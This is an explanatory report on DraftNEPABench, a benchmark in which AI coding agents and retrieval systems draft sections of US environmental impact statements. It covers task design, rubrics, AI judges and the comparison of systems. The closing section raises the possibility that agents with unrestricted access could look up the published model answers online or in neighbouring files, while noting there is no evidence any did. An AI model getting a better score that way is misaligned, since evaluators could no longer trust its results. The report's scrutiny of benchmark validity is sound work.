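# DraftNEPABench: a test of AI agents on drafting US environmental impact statements

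## What DraftNEPABench is and who made it

DraftNEPABench is a set of 102 writing tasks that measures how well AI systems draft sections of US environmental impact statements. An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the long report that a federal agency must publish before going ahead with a project likely to affect the environment significantly. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, made the benchmark with OpenAI. In each task, an AI system receives instructions and reference documents for one section of a published EIS and writes its own version. Graders then compare the draft with the published section and score it from 1 to 5 on a list of criteria. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues describe the tasks and give scores for systems that ran on three 2025 models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro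 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

DraftNEPABench is a benchmark that tests AI systems on drafting environmental impact statements, but does not draft them itself. PNNL likens benchmarks to standardized tests in its press release, *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Elsewhere in the release, PNNL is less clear about the distinction. The opening sentence promises agencies "powerful new tools", and a photo caption credits DraftNEPABench with extracting information from documents and refining drafts, which the tested systems do. Two weeks later, the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business repeated the confusion in the headline *PNNL, OpenAI team up on AI tool for federal permitting* (2026).

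The download page, PNNL's *DraftNEPABench*, clears this up. Each task is a folder with the instructions, the grading criteria, the reference documents and the published section, which PNNL withholds for some tasks to allow clean testing. The mix-up has some basis, because the accompanying code includes scripts that run commercial AI systems on the tasks, but those systems are products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A high score therefore applies only to one company's product running a particular model, and it goes out of date when the company replaces that model. Acharya and colleagues note that all three companies had released more capable models since the work began.

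In its announcement of the project, OpenAI (2026) said that the test covers well-specified drafting tasks with the relevant documents at hand, but not the ambiguity and discretion of a real permitting decision.

### NEPA and its three levels of review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) dates from January 1, 1970. It was the first federal law to regulate by means of an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. NEPA requires agencies to publicly analyse and consider the environmental impact of their actions. An agency may still approve a damaging project, but it must first investigate and document the damage. Bridges, power plants, transmission lines and factories can fall under NEPA when they need federal approval or money.

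How much writing a project requires depends on its likely effects. The compiled statute, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), defines three levels of review. The lightest is the categorical exclusion, for a category of actions that an agency has determined normally has no significant effect on the environment. The next is the environmental assessment, a concise public document for actions that have no reasonably foreseeable significant effect, or whose significance is unknown. An assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in the conclusion that the agency must write an EIS. The EIS is the highest level, for actions with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect.

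Most reviews never reach the level of an EIS. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, the nonprofit Clean Air Task Force counted about 31,500 energy-related reviews in 2026 and found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions. Environmental assessments and EISs made up the other 9 percent. The count draws on about 120,000 NEPA documents that PNNL collected. The Task Force warns that data from some key agencies are thin, so the exact percentage is uncertain, though the rough proportion is hardly in doubt. DraftNEPABench takes all of its tasks from EISs, so it tests AI on a kind of document that most federal energy projects never need.

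The number of EISs understates their importance because each one takes so long. TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work* cites figures from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA. The median time from the formal notice of intent to the final EIS was 2.8 years for statements that agencies finished from 2019 through 2024, and 2.2 years for 2024 alone.

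On June 3, 2023, Congress set page limits and deadlines to shorten environmental reviews, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. An environmental impact statement (EIS) may run to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposed action is of "extraordinary complexity", and an environmental assessment may run to 75. These limits exclude citations and appendices. The lead agency, which is responsible for preparing the document, has two years to complete an EIS and one year to complete an assessment. That period begins when the agency determines that the document is necessary, tells the applicant that an application for a right-of-way is complete, or issues a notice of intent, whichever is earliest.

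An agency that cannot meet its deadline may, in consultation with the applicant, extend it by the time needed to finish the document. If the agency misses the deadline without extending it, the project's sponsor can go to court, and the judge sets a new schedule, normally of no more than 90 days. The 2024 median of 2.2 years, slightly over the two-year target, is a poor test of the 2023 law because at least half of the statements counted that year must have begun before the law existed. On page limits, the Clean Air Task Force has found a modest reduction so far in the length of energy-related EISs.

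These are the rules as Congress wrote them in 2023. Congress has since added a one-year track for sponsors who pay a fee, and President Trump signed another permitting law on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

### What goes into an EIS

Acharya and colleagues describe the standard parts. To illustrate them, suppose a utility wants to run a power line across a wetland on federal land.

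- **Purpose and need** explains the goal and why anyone should act at all: a town on the far side is short of electricity.
- **Alternatives** sets out the proposed line and the other reasonable ways to reach the same goal, such as a longer route around the wetland. One alternative is always to do nothing.
- **Affected environment** describes the place as it is now, to give a baseline. This covers birds, soils and groundwater, and also archaeological sites, traffic, noise and the local economy.
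- **Environmental consequences** works out what the line and each alternative would do to that baseline, how badly and for how long.
- **Mitigation** lists the measures that would reduce the harm, for instance building outside the nesting season.

The statute also sets some requirements that apply to more than one of these parts. For example, the agency has to identify any irreversible commitment of federal resources and the adverse effects that it could not avoid.

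The sections of an EIS depend on one another. A narrow statement of purpose makes some alternatives unreasonable, and a careless baseline undermines every impact estimate based on it. Agency staff or contractors have written most EISs, often with many specialists each contributing a section, and Acharya and colleagues list keeping those sections consistent as a recurring difficulty. Each DraftNEPABench task covers only one section, or at most a baseline and the corresponding consequences, so a system could do well on all 102 tasks without ever having to keep a whole statement consistent.

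In DraftNEPABench, the research behind an impact statement, such as surveying birds and modelling groundwater, has already been done and is in the reference documents. The agent has to find the right facts in these technical reports, put them in the required order, cite them properly and keep the tone neutral. This is a real and tedious part of the job, and one that could plausibly be given to a machine.

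### The AI terms

A language model, such as GPT-5, is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. By itself, a model works only from its training and the text the user gives it, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A stack of environmental reports can easily exceed that limit.

The older way around this is search. Software splits the reference documents into passages, looks for those that best match the instructions, and gives them to the model, which uses them to write the draft. Acharya and colleagues call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It is the "retrieval baseline" in their study, the simpler system that a newer one is expected to beat. Its weakness is that if the search misses the page that gives a site's acreage, the model cannot go back and look for it.

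A coding agent is a language model with access to a command line, files and tools. Companies built such agents for programmers. The model issues a command, gets the result, and uses it to choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Little of this process is specific to software. An agent that can search code for a faulty function can also search reports for a groundwater measurement, and it can reread and revise a draft much as it tests and fixes a program. PNNL and OpenAI set out to learn how far these abilities carry over to drafting environmental impact statements. They tested OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

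The last term is the AI judge, a language model that grades drafts. It receives a draft and the rubric, which is the list of criteria for that task, and returns scores with reasons. The study produced far more drafts than human experts had time to read, so AI judges graded all of them and experts graded a sample. The study used three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each powered one of the agents, wrote drafts as a retrieval baseline and served as a judge, so every judge graded some of its own drafts.

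### The partners and the money

PNNL made DraftNEPABench within PermitAI, its programme for data, benchmarks and AI tools for environmental review. PermitAI began as a pilot project, funded by the Department of Energy's Office of Policy, to gather scattered NEPA records in one place. PNNL's web page *PermitAI* now lists four funders: the Office of Policy, two other offices of the Department, and the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large infrastructure projects. In the benchmark paper, the authors acknowledge support from the Office of Policy and PNNL, and list no funding from OpenAI.

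Ten of the paper's eleven authors work at PNNL and one, Rohan Nuttall, works at OpenAI. However, OpenAI says in its announcement that it and the PermitAI team designed the benchmark with 19 experts on NEPA reviews. OpenAI is also helping PNNL develop PermitAI's applications for agencies.

OpenAI has a stake in the results because it sells one of the three agents tested. It also wants faster permitting, which it calls essential to a competitive US economy, and expects approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall "from months to weeks". Few companies need data centers more than OpenAI does, and PNNL gives the siting of new data centers as an example of a project that can require an EIS. PNNL also has a stake, because its PermitAI project exists to speed up reviews and builds its own drafting software.

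There is no sign that the partners biased the test towards OpenAI's product, since Anthropic's Claude Code got the highest overall scores. But OpenAI and PNNL share an interest in coding agents in general looking useful for this work, and the ranking can't show whether that interest affected the test. The better safeguard is that PNNL has released most of the material, so outsiders can rerun the test and check the grading.

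### The order of events

OpenAI made the partnership and the benchmark public on February 26, 2026. The claim that agents could cut drafting time by up to roughly 15 percent comes from this announcement. The paper circulated as an undated preprint, and PNNL lists it as a 2026 manuscript. Acharya and colleagues (2026) had a ten-minute slot and a poster for it on May 27 at a new Association for Computing Machinery conference on AI agents in San Jose, California. PNNL describes the research as peer-reviewed.

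PNNL put out its own press release on June 29, four months after OpenAI's, and a second round of coverage followed. On July 2 the trade site ExecutiveGov reported that the two organisations "have partnered", presenting the partnership as new (Edwards, 2026, *PNNL, OpenAI Partner on DraftNEPABench to Advance Environmental Review Drafting*). The Tri-Cities paper ran its story about "a new tool" on July 13.

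OpenAI wrote of 18 federal agencies in February, and Edwards of 19 in July. Both figures come from the same list of 19 lead agencies, but one of these is Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, so 18 is the correct number of federal agencies. In the summer articles, PNNL was describing the same study and the same 102 tasks, with scores from 2025 models, though someone who read only those articles could well think they reported a second, more recent evaluation.

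## How the 102 drafting tasks were built

PNNL built each task from a section that an agency had already published. An expert wrote instructions for an AI system to draft the same section, along with a rubric for grading the result. The published section served as the model answer. Acharya and colleagues call it the ground truth, though some of these sections turned out to have faults.

### Choosing the sections

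The team started with a pilot of two tasks, then added 100 more by taking five sections, or parts of sections, from each of 20 published statements. In all, the tasks come from 22 statements, on actions as different as geothermal development, ecosystem restoration and the disposal of mine waste. The tasks are less varied than 102 tasks from separate statements would be, because each group of five shares a project and an agency, and probably some reference documents.

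Of the 19 lead agencies, 18 are federal and one is Hawaii's. Acharya and colleagues also write that their initial set of statements had 18 lead agencies, but they don't exclude Hawaii from that count. The difference is most likely due to the two pilot tasks, one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one from the Department of Energy. In the paper's table of agencies, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission have ten tasks each, which is two statements' worth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has six, the Department of Energy has one, and every other agency has five. Without the pilot, the Department of Energy drops off the list, which leaves 18 agencies including Hawaii's. The list also counts some departments separately from their own branches, such as the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration.

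Biological resources have the most tasks, 14, followed by water resources with nine. The team chose more tasks on these topics because they often involve long analyses and because agencies tend to split them up, for instance into groundwater and surface water. Cultural and historic resources, geology and soils, land use, noise, and socioeconomics have seven tasks each. There are only three tasks on purpose and need, three on mitigation, and one on alternatives. Acharya and colleagues explain that these parts of a statement rely heavily on input from the agency and the applicant.

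The tasks lean towards description. In a breakdown of 100 of them, 53 cover only the affected environment, meaning the place as it is now. Another 25 cover only environmental consequences, 15 combine the two, and the remaining 7 cover purpose and need, alternatives and mitigation. A high average score would therefore show mainly that a system can use documents to describe a place and the effects on it. It would be almost no evidence that the system can set out reasonable alternatives, since only one task covers them.

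The published sections average 1,266 words, or two to three pages, and have about six references each. Average length by agency ranges from 762 words for the Bureau of Land Management to 1,820 for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the average number of references ranges from four to eleven. The material includes text, tables and images, so an agent may have to extract a map from a report and put it in the draft.

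### What the experts wrote

Nineteen experts with experience drafting EISs wrote the tasks, an average of about five each. All had at least a bachelor's degree and most had an advanced one, in fields including biology, civil engineering, radiation health physics, anthropology and law. The project paid them their regular hourly rates. Each expert chose cases in their own field and wrote a task instruction and a rubric for each case.

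The AI system receives a task instruction that opens with a short description of the project and the section to write. The instruction then lists the references that the original drafters used for the published section, with a web address or file path for each. Next, it gives detailed instructions on the structure and content of the draft. It ends with success criteria, which repeat the main requirements and add ways to improve the result.

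The grader uses the rubric to score the draft from 1 to 5 on each criterion and explains each score. A 5 means the draft is fully correct and complete, a 4 means it is mostly correct with minor omissions, and a 3 means it is partly correct. A 2 means it is incomplete or has several factual errors, and a 1 means it is missing, seriously flawed or irrelevant. The rubrics contain more than 350 criteria in total.

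The team then checked by hand that the instruction had all its parts, the references were available and the rubric was complete. It also converted the files to Markdown, a plain-text format that the agents needed. Such checks catch dead links and empty fields, but they may miss outdated references and criteria that do not match the published section, and both of these problems came up later.

### The Los Alamos task

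Acharya and colleagues print a shortened example task about Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The published section comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program* (2023). The Department prefers to dilute its 34 metric tons of surplus plutonium and send it to a repository. Some of the processing could take place at Los Alamos, so the statement has to describe the laboratory as it is now, which it does in twelve subsections. The task is to write the first, on land use and "visual resources", the features that give a landscape its character.

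The system must take its facts from the references, including a 1986 government handbook on rating visual contrast. The section must have five paragraphs, and the instruction specifies what goes into them. The second paragraph, for example, must cover the geology, the vegetation, what the public can see of the laboratory, and the extent of its lights at night. The success criteria include short definitions of land use and visual resources, and a reference map.

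The rubric lists the five paragraphs in order. These are some of the facts that the published section gives in each:

1. **Land use across the laboratory.** The site covers about 40 square miles, with 47 adjoining technical areas and development on roughly 20 percent of the land. There is no farming or housing on laboratory property, though a privately owned mobile home community lies within the boundary.
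2. **The landscape and views of it.** Deep canyons cut through the mesas and expose rock that ranges from reddish orange to nearly white. Wildfires and the clearing of fuel have opened up the views, and people as far away as Santa Fe can see the area's lights at night.
3. **Technical Area 55.** This area of about 93 acres contains PF-4, the laboratory's plutonium building. The nearest "offsite public receptor", meaning the closest place outside the site where the work could affect members of the public, is 1,018 metres from PF-4.
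4. **Technical Area 52.** The project might put an office building and a warehouse in this area of about 69 acres. Juniper, ponderosa pine and pinyon grow on the undeveloped parts.
5. **Visual contrast.** Developed areas fall into Class IV, where human activity dominates the view. South of the road by Technical Area 55 the view is closer to Class III, where the natural landscape still dominates.

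The last paragraph takes some specialist knowledge. In a Bureau of Land Management contrast rating, an assessor compares a development with the existing landscape in form, line, colour and texture, and rates the contrast in each as none, weak, moderate or strong. The U.S. Department of Energy took the classes in the published section from its own 2015 supplemental statement on surplus plutonium, so the drafter did not have to make a new assessment. The section cites that statement about a dozen times in these five paragraphs. Much of the original drafting was evidently condensing and updating an earlier EIS. The task is therefore a fair sample of EIS drafting, but it also suits a language model well.

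The rubric has nine criteria. Because criteria differ from task to task, Acharya and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the criteria from every task into four broad categories, which let them compare scores across the benchmark. The Los Alamos criteria fall into the categories as follows.

| Criterion | What the grader checks | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | All five paragraphs, in the right order | Structure |
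| 2. Definitions | Correct definitions of land use and visual resources | Accuracy |
| 3. Site data | Location, acreage, technical areas, share developed, floor area, structures, housing and farming | Accuracy |
| 4. Views | Landforms, vegetation, rock colours, changes in the view, visibility to the public, night lights | Accuracy |
| 5. Technical Area 55 | Acreage, development, access, land use, vegetation, facilities, visibility, nearest offsite receptor | Accuracy |
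| 6. Technical Area 52 | Acreage, access, land use, vegetation, nearest offsite receptor | Accuracy |
| 7. Contrast ratings | Correct ratings for developed land, both sides of the road, and undeveloped land | Accuracy |
| 8. References | Sources for key data, consistent citations, figures or maps where applicable | Reference |
| 9. Clarity and tone | Formal, objective and precise language, without speculation or advocacy | Clarity |

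Six of the nine criteria count as accuracy. An accuracy score is a grade from 1 to 5, not the percentage of facts that a draft got right, and it also covers completeness. A draft in which every statement is true can still get a low accuracy score if it leaves out the acreage and the number of buildings. Some omissions also lower the structure score. A draft without the paragraph on Technical Area 52 loses marks under structure for the missing paragraph and under accuracy for the missing facts.

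Most rubrics are probably shorter than this one. If the rubrics contain about 350 criteria in total, the average task has fewer than four. But that figure may include each repeated criterion only once.

The Los Alamos rubric also has a small fault. Criterion 6 has the grader check the nearest offsite receptor for Technical Area 52, but the published section gives one only for Technical Area 55. The Department's own text would therefore fall short of the criterion, and if an agent worked out the missing distance from the references, the grader couldn't check it against the published section. One missing item is unlikely to change a score much, but this is the example the team chose to print, which suggests that other rubrics have similar errors.

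### The difficulty ratings

The experts also rated tasks from 1 (simple) to 4 (complex). They considered the section's length, its amount of technical detail and the part of the EIS it came from. The published figures cover 100 tasks, presumably all but the two pilot tasks.

| Rating | Typical tasks | Number of tasks | Average words | Average references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present conditions for simpler subjects, such as land use, noise or air quality | 22 | 1,054 | 7 |
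| 2 | Present conditions for biology or water; consequences of simple projects for simpler subjects | 31 | 1,225 | 8 |
| 3 | Consequences where either the subject or the project is complex; simpler sections that combine present conditions and consequences | 30 | 1,310 | 5 |
| 4 | Consequences where both are complex; harder combined sections; purpose and need, alternatives, mitigation | 17 | 1,557 | 6 |

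The Los Alamos task would be rated 1 under these rules. Sections rated 2 have the most references because descriptions of wildlife or water usually draw on many sources.

The ratings estimate how much effort a person would need to write the section. They were not meant to predict what an AI system would find hard, and the agents scored no worse on tasks with higher ratings. Acharya and colleagues suggest this may be because complex tasks come with richer structure and clearer constraints. If so, the instruction leaves less of the difficult work to the agent.

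### What a real drafter does that the agent does not

Someone writing the Los Alamos section for the Department of Energy would have started with much less than the agent does. They would have had to find out which parts of the laboratory the project might use, decide that Technical Areas 55 and 52 each deserved a paragraph, choose a method for judging visual impact, and work out which of the laboratory's many reports had usable figures. In the benchmark, an expert who has seen the finished section makes all these decisions for the agent. For example, the instruction to describe the lights at night is almost certainly there because the published section has a sentence about them.

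Detailed instructions make the drafts comparable. Without them, two competent specialists would write rather different sections, and a grader who compared either one with the published text would partly be measuring differences in judgement. The instructions also mean that the scores apply only to the work done after someone has decided what the section should contain and located the information.

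The selection of sources matters as much as the outline. Acharya and colleagues note that the material for a real EIS comes from project sponsors, cooperating agencies and separate studies, and that it varies in quality and completeness. The benchmark's references were already selected by the original drafters, who relied on them. OpenAI warns that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless explicitly told to. The benchmark was not designed to measure how often this happens, which an agency would need to know before giving an agent a folder of unsorted reports.

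The tasks are harder than real work in one respect, because the agent gets no expert comments and cannot revise its draft in response. OpenAI expects agencies to use such systems with feedback and several rounds of revision, which should produce better drafts than those in the benchmark. This is plausible, but producing a draft would then also take experts' time.

The rubrics leave out some qualities that an agency would care about. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria do not fully capture legal defensibility or the particular circumstances of a project. None of the nine Los Alamos criteria covers length, although Congress has limited the number of pages in an EIS. A grader following that rubric therefore has no clear reason to mark down an accurate, well-organised draft for being twice as long as it should be.

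### The public release

PNNL distributes the tasks through Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and AI models, where users have to log in and agree to share their contact information. Acharya and colleagues explain in the documentation that each task folder contains the instruction, rubric and published section as Word files, and the references mostly as PDFs. A separate file lists each task's agency, EIS title, section type, difficulty rating, number of references and published section length. The licence allows people to modify and redistribute the material if they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer.

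The code is in PNNL's PermitAI repository on GitHub. It includes scripts for running the AI systems and for grading the drafts with AI judges, and notebooks for analysing the results.

PNNL withholds the published section for some "held-out" tasks to keep developers from training models on the answers. But the protection is weak, because final EISs are public documents and the list of tasks includes their titles. The Los Alamos section, for example, is on the Department of Energy's website, and the agents in the study could have found it because they had web access. A model might also have seen the text in training. Acharya and colleagues do not list this risk among the benchmark's limitations. The agents' drafts scored far enough below 5 that wholesale copying seems unlikely, but if a future system did extremely well on these tasks, it would be worth checking whether it had copied the published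 sections.

DraftNEPABench is one of seven benchmarks in NEPABench, PNNL's larger collection of tests for AI in environmental permitting. The others cover work such as answering questions about NEPA documents, extracting information from them and sorting public comments. The 102 drafting tasks are a tiny part of the collection's more than 10,000 test items, which is understandable because an expert has to write each instruction and rubric by hand.

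### Faults in the model answers

OpenAI reports that when the partners reviewed drafts that had done badly, they traced some apparent errors to outdated references and weak evaluation criteria rather than to the AI system, and updated the rubrics as a result. Acharya and colleagues add that some of the published sections lacked citations or contained outdated regulatory information.

Outdated reference answers are a particular problem when agents can search the web. An agent might find a current regulation where the published section cites an older one, or a newer count of the buildings at Los Alamos. Its draft is then more useful to an agency but no longer matches the published section. Acharya and colleagues told the human experts to accept newer information where appropriate, and found that AI judges graded such drafts more strictly.

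This probably made the AI judges' scores for the agents a little too low. The effect on the retrieval baselines should have been smaller, because they worked mainly from passages in the supplied references. Revising the rubrics may instead have made scores too high. Correcting bad criteria is clearly right, but the partners describe finding them by looking at failures, which would miss any weak criterion that gave a poor draft a high score. Neither OpenAI nor Acharya and colleagues say how many rubrics changed or report a similar review of the drafts that scored well.

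## How the AI systems wrote their drafts

Each of the three models ran in two setups, as a retrieval baseline and inside its maker's coding agent, which makes six systems. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, each system wrote five drafts per task, and the published scores are averages of those five. The total was 510 drafts per system and 3,060 overall.

### The retrieval baselines

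PNNL had some reason to expect the retrieval baselines to work. In its earlier test on EISs, *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), models of that time answered questions better when given retrieved passages than when given the whole PDF, and best when given exactly the right passage.

Acharya and colleagues produced the baseline drafts in four steps:

1. The team split the detailed instructions for the task into separate search queries.
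2. A language model rewrote the queries to make sense by themselves, since a line such as "describe the vegetation" is useless to a search engine that doesn't know which site it refers to. The prompt allowed at most 20 rewritten queries.
3. Software ran both sets of queries against an index of the reference PDFs. To build the index, an OpenAI model called text-embedding-3-small turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search converts a query in the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers, up to a fixed number, k.
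4. The drafting model received these passages with the full task instruction and wrote the section. Its prompt also told it to check the success criteria and add references.

The model that rewrites the queries receives the task instruction but none of the references, so its queries may not match the content or wording of the reports. Some lines of the instruction also make poor queries. For example, one line in the Los Alamos task sets the length at five paragraphs, and no passage in a laboratory report will help with that. Acharya and colleagues do not give the value of k or the length of a passage, which together determine how much of the references the model can use in its draft.

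Under the drafting prompt, the model should use the web addresses in the task instruction if the search supplies no context. But the baselines are not described as having a browser. Without one, a model couldn't open those pages and would have to leave the information out, rely on what it learned in training, or make something up.

### The coding agents

Each agent worked from three sets of instructions: general ones that were the same for every task, the task instruction, and "wrap-up" instructions for the end. Acharya and colleagues summarise the procedure in eight steps:

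1. Set up a workspace and read the task instruction.
2. Write a plan. The agent also keeps a scratchpad, where it logs its thoughts and what it has done.
3. Convert the reference PDFs to text, which makes them searchable from the command line.
4. Explore the references, with a web browser for those that the instruction lists by web address.
5. Extract figures.
6. Draft the section.
7. Check the draft for quality and completeness.
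8. Save the final version as Markdown and as a web page, and tidy up the working files.

The team gave the agents "unrestricted access" so they could work without human feedback. In everyday use, coding agents often stop to ask permission before running a command.

A baseline finishes all its searches before it starts writing, while an agent can follow a page's reference to an appendix or go back to the sources when it finds a gap in its draft.

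OpenAI argues that a command line lets a model use "more general strategies" than heuristics that engineers write by hand. The argument has some merit, since nobody had to build special software for environmental reports. However, people did write the eight-step procedure that PNNL gave the agents, and some of the agents' success may be due to it. An agency that gave the same product a one-line request might get a worse draft.

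### How the Los Alamos facts could get lost

In the Los Alamos task, for example, either kind of system could easily miss something. The rubric requires at least 26 separate facts about the laboratory and the two technical areas, in addition to the contrast ratings. The U.S. Department of Energy's published section cites the sources where the original drafters found these facts.

For example, the published section lists juniper, ponderosa pine and pinyon as the trees in Technical Area 52, and cites section 2.8.1 of a 2023 document from the laboratory. Elsewhere in the same EIS, the chapter on wildlife and plants mentions only ponderosa pine and cites section 2.5.1.1 of that document. The laboratory apparently described the same trees twice, once more fully. If a baseline's search returned only the shorter description, the model would write that ponderosa pine grows there. This would be true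 but incomplete, and nothing in the search results would show that other trees were missing.

An agent could search the document for every mention of the area and find both descriptions, or it could stop at the first one and make the same mistake.

The distance from the plutonium building to the nearest place where the building could affect the public is harder to find than the acreage and vegetation of Technical Area 55. The distance is in section 2.2.1.2.1 of the laboratory's document, and the acreage and vegetation are in section 2.8.3. A baseline query about land use would tend to retrieve passages about land use, but the distance may well be among passages about radiation.

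Agents have a different problem, because they often search for exact words. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with searching by meaning. A command such as grep, the standard tool for searching text, finds nothing unless the agent guesses a word that is in the document. An agent that searches for "receptor" will miss a sentence about "the nearest resident", though it can then try another word. Searching by meaning works better when the wording differs, but it also returns passages that merely share a topic with the question.

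Some of the information is in figures. The Department cites a figure in the laboratory's document, as well as an earlier EIS, for the official land-use categories of both technical areas. A text index may include a map's caption but not what its colours mean. Unlike the baselines, the agents had a step for extracting figures, which also let them put a map in the draft, as the Los Alamos success criteria require. An agent that can copy a map into a draft could still misread it.

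Either kind of system could find the right facts but put them in the wrong place, for example by swapping the acreages of Technical Areas 55 and 52. A completeness check would catch a missing acreage, but not a swapped one unless the agent went back to the source.

### Time and tokens

Acharya and colleagues measured how long each agent took per task and how many tokens it used. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The number after each ± shows how much the runs varied, presumably as a standard deviation.

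| Agent | Minutes per task | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 7.7 ± 4.9 | 1.27 ± 0.81 |
| Claude Code | 12.4 ± 4.8 | 2.40 ± 0.99 |
| Gemini CLI | 13.7 ± 27.1 | 6.60 ± 11.77 |

The average published section is roughly 1,700 tokens long, so even Codex CLI processed around 750 times that much text. Most of this was probably reading, because the model rereads the work so far each time the agent chooses its next command. A reference page opened early can therefore be counted dozens of times.

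Gemini CLI averaged 13.7 minutes per run, but a typical run was probably quicker. The variation was about twice the average for time and nearly twice for tokens. Since no run can take less than zero minutes, a few extremely long runs must have pulled the average time up. Claude Code took longer than Codex CLI, but its runs varied the least of the three agents relative to their average. Gemini CLI used the most tokens and got the lowest scores of the three from the AI judges, so using more tokens did not reliably produce better drafts.

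The token counts alone are not enough to work out what the drafts cost, because companies charge different prices for reading and writing and often discount text that the model has already processed. Acharya and colleagues report no costs in dollars, and no times or token counts for the baselines. The baselines almost certainly used far less computing, because they wrote each draft in one go from a limited set of passages. With a similar amount of computing, a baseline could have run more searches and written a second draft, which might have closed some of the gap.

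The five-minute difference in running time between Codex CLI and Claude Code hardly matters to an agency when the median EIS takes more than two years. The running times also leave out the time an expert spends writing the instruction and checking the draft, which matters much more for whether an agent saves any work.

### What the comparison can and cannot explain

The agents scored well above the baselines. Acharya and colleagues credit "agentic planning and iterative refinement" with improving the organisation of the drafts and their use of references, but the experiment can't establish that, because planning and refinement were only two of many differences between the agents and the baselines. Comparing whole systems is still sensible for an agency choosing between two finished products.

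| | Retrieval baseline | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| References | Passages that the search returned | Whole files, as often as needed |
| Searching | Ends before drafting starts | Can continue during drafting |
| Web | No browser described | Browser and web search |
| Figures | No extraction step | Separate extraction step |
| Planning | No separate step | Written plan and scratchpad |
| Checking | One line in the drafting prompt | Separate step and wrap-up instructions |

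The models' settings may also have differed. Codex CLI ran GPT-5 with "high reasoning", a setting that makes the model work longer on a problem before it answers. Acharya and colleagues give no reasoning setting for the GPT-5 baseline. If the baseline ran on a lower one, the agent had an advantage unrelated to files or tools.

The baselines were also fairly basic, and Acharya and colleagues call them "vanilla" RAG in the abstract. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) mentions one of the improvements developers have since made, which is to have a language model re-sort the search results so that the most useful come first. PNNL doesn't describe using this step.

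The baselines' scores for structure are another reason to suspect that the set-up held the models back. They averaged below 2 out of 5, although each model's prompt contained the full instruction, including the required structure. GPT-5 can certainly write five paragraphs in a given order, and a weak search doesn't by itself explain a badly organised draft. Perhaps the models left out parts for which the search had found nothing, or perhaps the prompt was at fault.

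Sen and colleagues show how one might separate these effects. They tested newer models in the same three commercial agents and in Chronos, an agent of their own, on 116 questions about long chat histories. They varied whether the agent searched by exact text or by meaning, and how it received the results. When the results appeared directly in the conversation, exact text search was more accurate than search by meaning for all ten pairings of model and agent. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI had an accuracy of 93.1 percent with exact text search and 75.9 percent with search by meaning. When the same text search saved its results to a file that the agent had to open, accuracy fell to 55.2 percent.

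The agent software around the model mattered about as much as the type of search. With text search, Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.1 percent in Chronos and 76.7 percent in Claude Code. Chronos had an advantage because its instructions depended on the type of question and it began each question with 15 results from a search by meaning. But in a second experiment with the full chat histories, Claude Code did better, with 94.0 percent to Chronos's 89.7 percent. Sen and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It would be unwise to rely on any one of these percentages, but the differences suggest that details of a set-up can change a model's results a great deal.

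Text search may still not be best for environmental statements. The chat questions often had short, literal answers such as a date or a number. Some facts in an EIS are similar, such as the acreage of Technical Area 55, but a description of how visible a site is may draw on several differently worded passages. According to *Beyond Top-K* (2026), earlier comparisons of this kind were also mostly about finding the right file among many. In a task with about six references, the harder part is often finding the right place within one very long report.

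A cheaper system, somewhere between PNNL's basic baseline and a full agent, might draft EIS sections nearly as well as the agent, but PNNL did not test one. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* cites Agentless, a 2025 system for fixing software that matched full agent frameworks with a simple routine of searching and reading.

The comparison among the three agents is fairer, because all three got the same instructions. But each agent ran only its own maker's model, so we can't tell how much of the ranking is due to the models and how much to the software around them. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three models as a baseline, yet Claude Code did better than Codex CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be especially good at using tools, or Anthropic may have built better software around it, or both.

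Finding out what helped would require rerunning the same tasks with one change at a time, such as removing an agent's web access, removing its final check, or letting the baseline revise its draft. Others could do this with PNNL's scripts, preferably on current models.

### Could the agents have seen the answers?

The agents could find the published sections online, which is a more serious problem than an uneven comparison. The task instruction can lead straight to them. In the Los Alamos example, its first sentence names the final EIS. Acharya and colleagues describe no step that kept the agents away from the published statements. The team could have blocked particular sites and documents, though not the whole web, because some references were available only by web address.

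Acharya and colleagues tell users of the public release to place the task folders, with most of their contents, inside the repository that runs the agents. Except for the held-out tasks, those folders contain the published section, so an agent with unrestricted access could also find the answer by listing nearby files. The scripts may well copy only the instruction and references to a separate workspace, and the original study may have used a different arrangement. Before rerunning the benchmark, it is worth checking whether agents can reach the published sections.

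None of this is evidence that an agent copied anything, and copying would not explain the newer information in some of the agents' drafts. But an agent could benefit without copying a whole section. It could look up one missing distance, or see how the original drafters arranged their paragraphs, and still get a middling score. Any such help would have widened the gap between agents and baselines, since the baselines had no obvious way to get it.

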